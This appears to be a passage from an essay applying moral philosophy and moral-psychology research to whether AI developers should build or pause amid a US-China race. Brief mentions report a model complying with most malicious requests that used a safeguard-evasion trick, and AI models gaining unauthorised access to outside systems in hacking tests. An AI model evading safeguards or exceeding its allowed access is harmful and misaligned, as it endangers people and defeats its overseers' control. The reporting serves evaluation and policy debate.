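One developer's constraint can also change what a neutral developer should do. If the neutral developer is sure that the constrained one will pause in any case, it no longer has a reason to build, since building alone would raise the risk from 1% to 5%. But this works only if the unconstrained developer cares about the total risk. A competitor that wants to win the market may see the pause as an opportunity, and the risk would then be 15%.

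Each developer puts the risk at 5% if it alone builds and 15% if only the other does, and they can't both be right. If they agreed that the risk would be 5% in either case, even a neutral developer should pause, whatever the other did. The danger in this example therefore comes largely from each company's belief that it is more careful than the other. An outside comparison of their safety work might help more than a better moral theory.

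### How agent-relative aims can defeat themselves

Parfit described cases in which people do worse by their own standards because they all follow an agent-relative morality. Suppose two parents can't communicate, and each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If each saves their own child, both children suffer the greater harm, though they would have suffered only the lesser one if each parent had saved the other's child. Parfit called a morality directly collectively self-defeating if everyone achieves their aims less well when they all successfully follow it.

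Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, applies this to constraints. Charlie and Debbie have a powerful desire to kill, and each will kill three children unless someone intervenes. Each has a drug that can prevent either one of their own killings or two of the other person's. If both care most about preventing their own killings, they treat themselves, and each still kills two children. If they treated each other, each would kill only one.

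AI developers could face the same problem in sharing safety work. Suppose two developers will both build systems that each carry a 5% risk. Each has a team that could lower its own system's risk by 1 percentage point, or lower the other system's risk by 2 points by spotting flaws the other developer has overlooked. With *w* at 3, keeping the team is worth 3 weighted points and lending it is worth only 2, so both keep their teams. Each system then has a 4% risk, and each developer's score is 16. If they had exchanged teams, each system would have had a 3% risk, and both scores would have been 12. Neutral developers would have lent their teams even without an agreement, because lending lowers the risk by more than keeping does.

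Giving a high weight to the harm one causes therefore helps when safety depends on each developer holding back, but it can hinder safety when developers need to help others with their systems.

Parfit proposed revising the morality for these cases. People should ideally do what would achieve everyone's aims better, and each person should do their part if enough others will do theirs. Hammerton builds this into agent-relative rankings by placing the outcomes in which people cooperate above those in which they don't. He argues that we have a reason to do this besides saving the theory, because Parfit had already argued that it is a mistake to judge each act alone and ignore what people do together.

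*Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* argues that a morality doesn't have to pass Parfit's test. Parfit's reason for the test was that most accounts of morality treat it as an answer to the question "How should we all act?", and a good answer shouldn't frustrate the aims of everyone who follows it. But even someone who rejects the test should see the value of an exchange. The parents in Parfit's example are stuck because they can't communicate or influence each other, whereas two AI companies can sign a contract to examine each other's systems.

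### Which ranking suits whom

An engineer who is easy to replace changes the total risk very little by leaving. Staying and leaving are then almost tied in an agent-neutral ranking, so even a weight slightly above 1 on the harm the engineer would help to do can favour leaving. The engineer can give heavy weight to their own part in a catastrophe without expecting the whole company to do the same.

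Anthropic's view that what matters is the risk from all developers together implies a weight close to 1 for a company. But Parfit offers a reason for caution that even a consequentialist can accept, which is that we easily persuade ourselves that what we want to do will have good effects. For example, he argues that it would be better if we were strongly disposed not to kill unless we believed that killing would make the outcome very much better.

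A company that expects to profit from building is open to the same self-deception. If it tends to estimate its own risk at half the true figure, doubling *w* exactly corrects the error. Suppose it also thinks that doing harm deserves a weight of 1.5 for moral reasons. It should then use a weight of 3, which is enough to favour a pause in the worked example. If independent reviewers have already corrected its estimate, it should use 1.5, which favours building.

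A regulator has no reason to prefer a catastrophe from one company's system to an equal catastrophe from another's, so its ranking of companies' catastrophes should be agent-neutral. But the best way for it to reduce the overall risk of catastrophe may still be to limit the risk that each company creates, just as governments try to reduce road deaths by setting a speed limit for every driver. If companies could exceed their limits whenever they judged that this made the world safer overall, each could use its own forecast to justify an exception.

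Unlike the developer in the worked example, a regulator can also make several companies pause at once. In the two-developer case, this would reduce the risk to 1% whatever the companies thought of each other. Anthropic says the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. But a national regulator can't bind companies in other countries, so if it pauses companies at home, it has to forecast what their foreign rivals will do.

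## Separating loyalty to a country or company from responsibility for harm

An American regulator who has to forecast what Chinese companies will do may also feel that a catastrophe from a Chinese company's system would be worse than an equal one from an American company's. An engineer may feel the same way about a competitor across the street. These feelings are agent-relative, but they come from loyalty. Because they make the rival's catastrophe look worse, they usually favour building, even though the doctrine of doing and allowing favours pausing.

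Suppose all the rivals in the worked example are foreign. A developer that puts a weight of 3 on harm it does should pause, because building scores 20 and pausing scores 15. If it also counts foreign companies' catastrophes double, building scores 25 and pausing scores 30, so it should build. Doubling that weight out of loyalty overrides the constraint against doing harm, even though the evidence about the risks hasn't changed.

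### What people owe to their own side

Samuel Scheffler, who defended the distinction between doing and allowing, has also argued that people who value a relationship for its own sake see it as a source of special duties. Philosophers call these associative duties. A father who saw no more reason to help his daughter than to help a stranger would not value his relationship with her as parents normally do.

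In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan argues that such duties come from the relationship itself, not from anyone's feelings about it. If caring more about some people were enough to justify favouring them, racists could defend favouring their own race. McMahan accepts that everyone has equal worth, but thinks our relations with particular people can give us reasons that others don't share.

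It is harder to explain why belonging to the same nation should justify partiality, since most compatriots never meet. McMahan argues that compatriots owe each other fair play because they cooperate in countless ways, and that they owe their nation gratitude for its language, culture and institutions. Thomas Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality*, appeals to their shared history of doing good or suffering together. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that national communities have value in themselves and help people to pursue democracy and social justice.

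Cosmopolitan critics reply that nobody chooses where to be born. Joseph Carens, in a passage cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice*, compares the advantages of being born in the right country to an "almost feudal" privilege.

A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even defenders of partiality limit what it can justify. McMahan thinks parents may buy their child an expensive present when the money would do more good elsewhere, and may save their own child from harm instead of two strangers' children. But he thinks they may not kill an innocent child, even if its organs would save two of their own. He expects the limits to be stricter for compatriots, who have a weaker claim on us than our families do. Miller also holds that partiality must respect outsiders' human rights, including their right not to be harmed by us.

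An American company might reasonably offer a new medicine to American patients first. If it had enough staff to protect only some hospitals from cyberattacks, it might start with those at home. But it could not appeal to loyalty to justify launching a system that made Americans safer by putting foreigners in danger. Defenders of loyalty think it is weakest as a reason for overriding the constraint against doing harm.

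National loyalty may justify harm in war that it couldn't justify elsewhere. Some philosophers doubt this, since national loyalty can't justify killing in other situations. Jeremy Davis replies in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that some relationships, including nationality, give people reasons only in particular contexts. Even if he is right about war, a company that launches a risky product in peacetime is not at war, and most of the people it endangers have never threatened anyone.

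### When everyone dies

Loyalty is a reason to care about who suffers, which is different from caring about who launched the system. If a catastrophe kills everyone, Americans die whether the system came from California or Beijing. Suppose an American counts each of about 340 million American lives ten times. Human extinction then becomes about 38% worse, whichever company causes it. Loyalty therefore gives the developer no reason to count foreign companies' catastrophes double, and the developer should go back to comparing 20 with 15.

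Analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the AI race between the two countries could take all of humanity "off a cliff". If they are right, patriots in both countries have the same reason to want it to slow down. Politicians often talk as if winning the race would protect the winner. Donald Trump, for example, has repeatedly declared that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

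The US and Chinese governments have begun to act on this shared interest. According to China's ambassador, Xie Feng, they held their first AI dialogue in September and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026).

Many people in China don't fear extinction from AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue system by switching it off and shutting down the internet. The disagreement is about whether people could stop such a system, and someone could hold either view without special loyalty to their country.

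### When one side entrenches its power

Who wins matters much more if people survive under a government that has used AI to make its rule permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must lead for this reason. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI could replace those people. It also warns that an army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thinks would also make cooperation with China on safety more likely.

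*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei making a similar case. He says a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies are working to prevent. He thinks that even if these projects kept control of their systems, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

Anthropic's representatives have given Congress both impartial and partial reasons for an American lead in AI. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, testified that AI built in democracies would be better "for all of humanity" (Clark 2025). Six months later, Chhabra (2025) told senators that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. If Clark's reason is sound, it should persuade a Brazilian or Chinese citizen as much as an American. McMahan similarly argues that if the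 qualities people admire in a nation really are good by any standard, foreigners have the same reason to favour it as its own members do.

The two kinds of reason can lead to different policies. A company that wanted an American lead for everyone's sake would also want limits on what the American government could do with its systems, while one that cared only about American power would have less reason to insist on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei accepts some limits, including absolute bans on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

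Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei doesn't explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Drones also require factories, minerals and trained crews, so a slightly better model wouldn't win a war by itself. An overwhelming American lead might provoke China to attack before that lead became permanent. These are good reasons not to treat every lead as decisive.

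Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's systems would obey China. This criticism is less convincing, because Amodei discusses military domination as something that might happen if the Chinese projects did keep control of their AI.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government is authoritarian because of how it treats its own people, which doesn't make it a threat to others. The essay points out that Amodei himself expects Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. This objection weakens the case for an American lead as a way to protect Americans. It weakens Clark's argument much less, because anyone who cares equally about everybody has to count the suffering of 1.4 billion Chinese people too.

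Even a strong case against dictatorship may not justify building. Suppose that, of the 10 extra points of risk after a pause, 4 are a risk of extinction and 6 are a risk of a permanent dictatorship. Let extinction count as 1 and the dictatorship as *v*. Building adds 5 points of extinction risk and removes 4 + 6*v* points of expected harm, so a developer who considers only outcomes should build if *v* is above one-sixth. If building also creates a 2% risk that the developer's own government will entrench itself, *v* must be above one-quarter.

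If we leave out that extra 2% and instead give the harm the developer does a weight of 3, its 5 points count as 15. Building is then better only if *v* is above about 1.8, which means the developer would have to think a permanent dictatorship nearly twice as bad as human extinction.

### The same argument in reverse

Some Chinese scholars make the same argument for China to lead. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, Zhou (2026) reports on an article in which Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen) warns that China must overhaul how it trains and funds researchers or risk losing its technological sovereignty and national security. In *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, accuses Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and says that China will never allow any country to dominate the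 technology.

Chinese officials more often appeal to everyone's interests. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), President Xi Jinping opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" and said that AI development should not be a "solo performance". But impartial language from either government doesn't prove an impartial motive. A country with fewer advanced chips benefits from a rule against dominance, just as the leading country benefits from a rule that the leader should stay ahead.

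Both countries could sincerely accept the rule that each nation should put its own security first. McMahan would call this rule formally impartial because it doesn't single out any nation, even though following it means favouring one's own. But if both countries believe they can be secure only by leading, at least one must fail to lead, and each gives the other a reason to hurry.

### Exchanging the names

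To test whether a judgment depends on loyalty, an evaluator can rank two developers on the evidence about how they test and protect their systems, then swap the developers' names and rank them again. If the better safety record comes first under either name, the ranking holds. If the home company comes first both times, loyalty probably decided the ranking.

Anthropic cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. If the figures were reversed, someone who had used them to argue that an American lead would reduce misuse should prefer a Chinese lead on that point. They should also ask whether they would have believed the actual result if a Chinese government laboratory had produced it.

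*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. If a Chinese company had reported them, some Americans would surely have cited them as proof of Chinese recklessness. But Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, and judging companies by a simple count of incidents would punish them for being open. By Anthropic's account, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety results as of 2025. The other ten may have run tests in private, though outsiders have less reason to trust them.

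Chinese state media have made a similar comparison over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026) quotes a People's Daily commentary that accuses Americans of "naked double standards". The commentary says they call distillation standard practice when American companies do it but an attack when Chinese companies do. The charge is fair only if the conduct stays the same when the countries are swapped, including whether the model's developer gave permission. China offers its open models for others to use, whereas Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of taking American companies' work without permission.

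Anthropic objects that Chinese labs often release open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A terrorist could do the same with an open American model, and ABC News reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants more of those to counter China.

We can also infer from a company's name which government it answers to, so someone might favour an American company over a Chinese one with a better safety record because they fear what the Chinese government would do with the safer company. To test this reason, we have to swap the countries' political institutions as well. If China had free elections and independent courts and the United States were a dictatorship, an American who still wanted the American company to win would not be relying on the benefits of democracy.

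A developer applying the test to itself should first rank the two companies as if it had no connection with either. It can then add any extra weight it gives to harm it does. This separates its responsibility for its own system from any preference for its staff and shareholders.

If the most careful developer should lead, then a developer should stand aside when an outside review finds that a competitor is more careful, and perhaps help that competitor. An executive who would refuse has reasons besides safety for wanting their own company to lead.

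In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere, but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf adds that people who think of Amodei as "the good AI guy" will see responsible leadership in his essay, while others will see salesmanship. One remedy would be to give reviewers the safety evidence without the companies' names, though experts might still recognise the companies because there are so few. Karpf also expects evaluators who work inside an AI company for much less pay than its staff to eventually apply for jobs there. Including reviewers from rival countries who have no prospect of working for either company would help. If American and Chinese reviewers independently agreed that one developer was safer, loyalty to their own countries could not explain the agreement.

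## Checking the verdict against experiments on moral judgment

Reviewers from rival countries may agree about which developer is safer and still share a mistake. The earlier steps relied on people's reactions to cases such as Kamm's driver, Foot's judge and the jumper above the net. Psychologists study such reactions by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether people judge it differently. Their experiments can show that a verdict depends on something nobody would offer as a reason for it, though they can't settle whether a developer should pause.

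### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about a vaccine that would prevent a deadly childhood disease but would kill some children. Many refused it unless it killed far fewer children than the disease, and doubt about the vaccine's risks made them more reluctant. In the worked example, building resembles a vaccine that kills five children for every ten it saves from the disease. Someone who would refuse that vaccine has much the same reason to pause rather than build.

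Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked people to judge a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it, and in both versions he hopes the opponent will fall ill. Many people thought recommending the dressing was worse. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated the finding in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* and extended it to judgments of causality, intent and regret.

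The size of the effect is uncertain. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* combined 21 samples from 13 articles, whose findings were inconsistent, and estimated an average effect of 0.80 standard deviations. The version Yeung and colleagues published in 2022 lowered the estimate to 0.45. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means that a random person judging the action has about a 62% chance of rating it worse than a random person judging the omission, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect measures how far apart people's ratings of actions and omissions are, so it doesn't mean that harm we do deserves 1.45 times the weight of harm we allow.

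The word "bias" implies that people are making a mistake, which defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would deny. But Cushman and Young (2011) give some reason to suspect a mistake, because they found that the difference between actions and omissions affects moral judgment mainly by making people see someone who acts as more of a cause. Neglect can cause harm too, as with the unwatered houseplants, so "it didn't cause anything" is not a good enough argument for excusing a pause.

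People's judgments also depend on whether they see the options separately or together. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* describes two studies of policies that either harmed a resource to prevent greater harm to it or let the greater harm happen. When people saw one policy alone, their approval of doing harm depended on how strongly they endorsed moral rules and on whether they tended to think intuitively or deliberately. When they saw both policies together, the total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not.

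The table for the worked example puts building and pausing side by side, which may encourage readers to look only at the totals. That could correct a neglect of numbers or hide a real moral difference, and we can't tell which from the studies. A developer could ask some reviewers to judge building alone, others to judge pausing alone, and a third group to compare them. If the groups disagree, the developer should find out why before relying on any group's judgment.

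### How disapproval changes the label

Barry and colleagues ran three experiments on enabling harm, each with 240 American participants recruited online. Each participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, removes a rock that would have stopped it, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, or fails to put a rock in the cart's way. In half the stories, John knows that Tom is in danger and could easily have acted otherwise, while in the other half he couldn't have known.

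In the first experiment, participants judged whether John did harm or allowed it. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that he should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Called doing harm if he knew | Called doing harm if he didn't know | Should compensate if he knew | Should compensate if he didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% | 57% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
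| Removes the rock | 63% | 20% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 60% | 40% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Doesn't stop the cart | 10% | 7% | 4.3 | 2.6 |

People's judgments about removing the rock fell between their judgments about pushing the cart and failing to stop it. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option. For removing the rock, 37% chose it if John knew and 63% if he didn't. Barry and colleagues take this as evidence for a separate category. But 53% also chose "enabling" when John unknowingly pushed the cart, which involves no barrier. Some participants may have just wanted a milder word than "doing".

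When judging compensation, people treated removing the rock almost like pushing the cart if John knew about Tom, and like failing to stop the cart if he didn't. A developer that knowingly switches off a safety service is closer to the case where John knew, but John could have left the rock alone without giving anything up, while running the service may be expensive.

The table also shows that John's knowledge affected what people called his act. Across all the stories, the odds of choosing "allowing" were about three and a half times as high when he didn't know about Tom as when he did, though his movements were the same. In two earlier experiments, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (*Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, 2008) found that people are more likely to call behaviour "doing" if they think it morally bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rodríguez-Arias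 and colleagues reported a similar effect in end-of-life cases.

This creates a risk of arguing in a circle. Someone who thinks a pause would be cowardly may say the developer "handed the world to its rivals", and then condemn the pause because handing over the world sounds like doing harm. To avoid this, a developer can ask people to classify its conduct from a plain description that leaves out its motives.

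The circle may be less of a problem than it seems. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions influenced whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects influenced whether they called it a killing. People's moral judgments therefore didn't seem to depend on whether they called the act a killing. If that holds more widely, winning an argument about whether a pause "enables" or "allows" a catastrophe will change few people's minds about whether the pause is justified.

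### When somebody else acts later

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to read about chains of events that ended badly and rate how much each event caused the outcome and deserved blame. People gave higher ratings to deliberate acts than to accidents, to later events than to earlier ones, and to events whose harm was foreseeable. A rival's launch after a pause is deliberate and late in the chain, so we should expect people to focus on the rival and overlook the developer, whatever they think of Gewirth's principle.

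In a later experiment, two people did the same thing one after the other, and participants tended to pick the second as the cause. This tendency almost disappeared when only the first person had broken a rule. People who believed the developer had a duty to keep restraining its rivals might therefore blame it for stopping, even though the rivals acted afterwards.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) found that people judged whether an act was wrong mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, but their judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent caused harm. More strangely, someone who tried to cause harm and failed received less blame if the harm then came about in some other way than if it never happened. Yet an attempted poisoning is just as serious if the victim then dies in an unrelated accident. A developer that took a reckless risk and was lucky might similarly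 escape criticism if a rival's system then caused a disaster, because people would focus on the rival.

### The replacement excuse with real stakes

Most of these studies asked people to judge imaginary strangers. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 252 people, mostly students, a real choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. The participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

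A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups, although a member whose choice was decisive would have killed eight mice instead of one. People who thought their choice was less likely to matter were more willing to kill. In each of the 16 groups, at least one person took the money, so all the groups' mice died. This isn't surprising, because even if each person had only a 30% chance of taking the money, all eight would refuse in only about 6% of groups.

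The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and the laboratory would have killed them all if the experiment hadn't taken place. Participants learned this only afterwards, so it can't explain their choices.

In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Groups again behaved more selfishly than people who decided alone. When group members chose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after an earlier member had taken it. Repeating the choice made groups even more selfish, but on average had no effect on people who decided alone. The published version, by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), concludes that people's beliefs about whether their choice was decisive were a main reason for the results.

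Once one member had taken the money, a later refusal couldn't save the donation. The developer in the worked example can't use that excuse, because its system adds 5 points of risk of its own. If €10 is enough to make people give in to the thought that "it will happen anyway", a company with billions at stake should be very careful about using it where it isn't true.

Social norms may weaken the excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an early version of a study by Bartling and Özdemir, reported that people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but not when a norm condemned the selfish act. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir 2023) is more cautious, saying only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. If so, a shared rule against launching unsafe systems could help even before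 anyone enforces it. A rule that lets each company relax its safeguards when rivals do would help much less, because it makes the excuse part of the norm.

An earlier mouse experiment led Falk and Szech to argue in 2013 that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main effect but attributed it to repeated play rather than market interaction. AI companies face a similar choice with each new model, so their reluctance to take risks may also wear away over several releases, even if competition stays the same.

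### Whether framing undermines the doctrine

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the safer plan as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. When they described the same plan as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it. People care more about avoiding a loss than about getting an equal gain, and the wording affects whether they see the outcome as a loss or a gain.

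Critics such as Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong use this result against the doctrine of doing and allowing. Killing looks like imposing a loss and failing to save looks like withholding a gain, so the intuition that killing is worse may come from the same attitude to losses. They argue that if a change of wording can reverse that attitude, the intuition is poor evidence about morality.

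Kamm replied that everyone in the anti-venom case is healthy and faces the loss of their life, but it still seems wrong to drive over the one person in the road. This is a good answer to the claim that attitudes to losses explain the whole doctrine, but it doesn't show that those attitudes have no influence on harder cases.

Wording affects moral judgment in general. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average difference of 0.50 standard deviations between people who read different wordings. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced this to 0.22. If judgments follow a bell curve, a random reader of one wording would then judge an act more favorably than a random reader of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. An effect of this size could sway a close decision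 about building, but it would hardly explain why Kamm's driver seems so clearly wrong.

Kamm also argued that wording can't change which acts are doings, because the right baseline is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. She made an exception for overdetermination, which may cover part of the AI race. "Not intervening" is also unclear for a company halfway through training a model, since it could mean stopping or letting the work go on.

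According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colombo objected that Kamm's argument already assumes a particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing. In a thesis, Colombo argues that the distinction incorporates our expectations about what people will do and ought to do, and that there may not always be a fact about where to draw it. But Colombo doesn't think this discredits the doctrine, because intuitions about ordinary cases can be reliable even if wording affects borderline ones. On this view, the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for harm, though it works less well in cases that are unusual or lack detail.

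Colombo's defence is the most convincing of these replies, but it is of limited help to a developer that wants to pause, because a race to build systems that could kill everyone is extremely unusual and the worked example leaves out nearly everything about the companies. Even if the doctrine withstands the debunking argument, it may be an unreliable guide here unless the developer can support it with reasons, such as Quinn's, that don't rest on a quick reaction to the case.

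### Asking a language model

A developer might ask an AI system to judge the case, hoping for an adviser without human biases. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), using 13 pairs of scenarios, found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. Lee and colleagues then tested eight models on 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it in agony. In the first version, the model decides whether to ask a friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model decides whether to stop them. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

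The models answered "no" to both questions in 30% of pairs on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also answered "yes" both times in 23% of pairs, so its low figure doesn't make it consistent. Among five more models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" both times in 18% of pairs, Grok 4.3 in 12% and GLM-4.6 in 25%. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, but on a random sample the first eight models averaged about 17%. The study included no human participants, so it doesn't show whether these models are more biased than people.

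A double "no" isn't always a mistake. In Kamm's case with five people on each track, someone who accepts the doctrine should leave the trolley alone whichever way it is heading, and this test would count that as bias. But reversing the default is a fairer test when the question is about a developer's own launch, because any catastrophe would come from the company's own system whether the board has to authorise the launch or cancel one already scheduled. An adviser that answers "no" to both questions is therefore responding to the wording.

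Telling a model to reason step by step reduced double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, but raised double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking it to imagine the reversed situation before answering raised double "no" answers to 57%. It is therefore better to ask a model the two questions in separate conversations. A developer should also test the model it plans to consult, because the results varied widely and companies have since released stronger models.

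### From mice and carts to catastrophes

In these experiments, the victims are mice, an imaginary man injured by a cart or a diner with an allergy. The researchers assigned people to different versions at random, so they can show that a detail such as wording or group size changed the answers. They can't show whether the same detail would matter as much to executives who have spent months thinking about human extinction. The executives' judgments might be more consistent because of their experience, or less consistent because of money and rivalry.

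The studies don't show how much weight harm we do should have either. It could be right to care more about harm we do whether everyone has an omission bias or nobody does. But a developer can remove any extra weight it can't defend. Suppose it gives harm it does a weight of 3, but finds that half of the extra weight disappears when it reverses the default. The weight then falls to 2, and building and pausing are tied in the worked example.

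It would be a mistake to correct only for omission bias, which favours pausing, while ignoring the replacement excuse, which favours building. A developer can check for each distortion by its sign:

- Omission bias: the board would refuse to authorise a launch but would also refuse to cancel the same launch if it were already on the calendar.
- Comparison effects: people approve of building when they see it beside pausing, but not when they judge it alone.
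- Disapproval in disguise: people change their minds about whether the developer did or allowed harm after learning its motives, although its conduct is the same.
- Fixation on the last act: blame moves from one company to another when only the order of events changes.
- The replacement excuse: a company says its own restraint would be useless, but rejects the same argument from a rival.
- Framing: people support building when they hear that it raises the chance of survival from 85% to 90%, but not when they hear that it lowers the chance of death from 15% to 10%.
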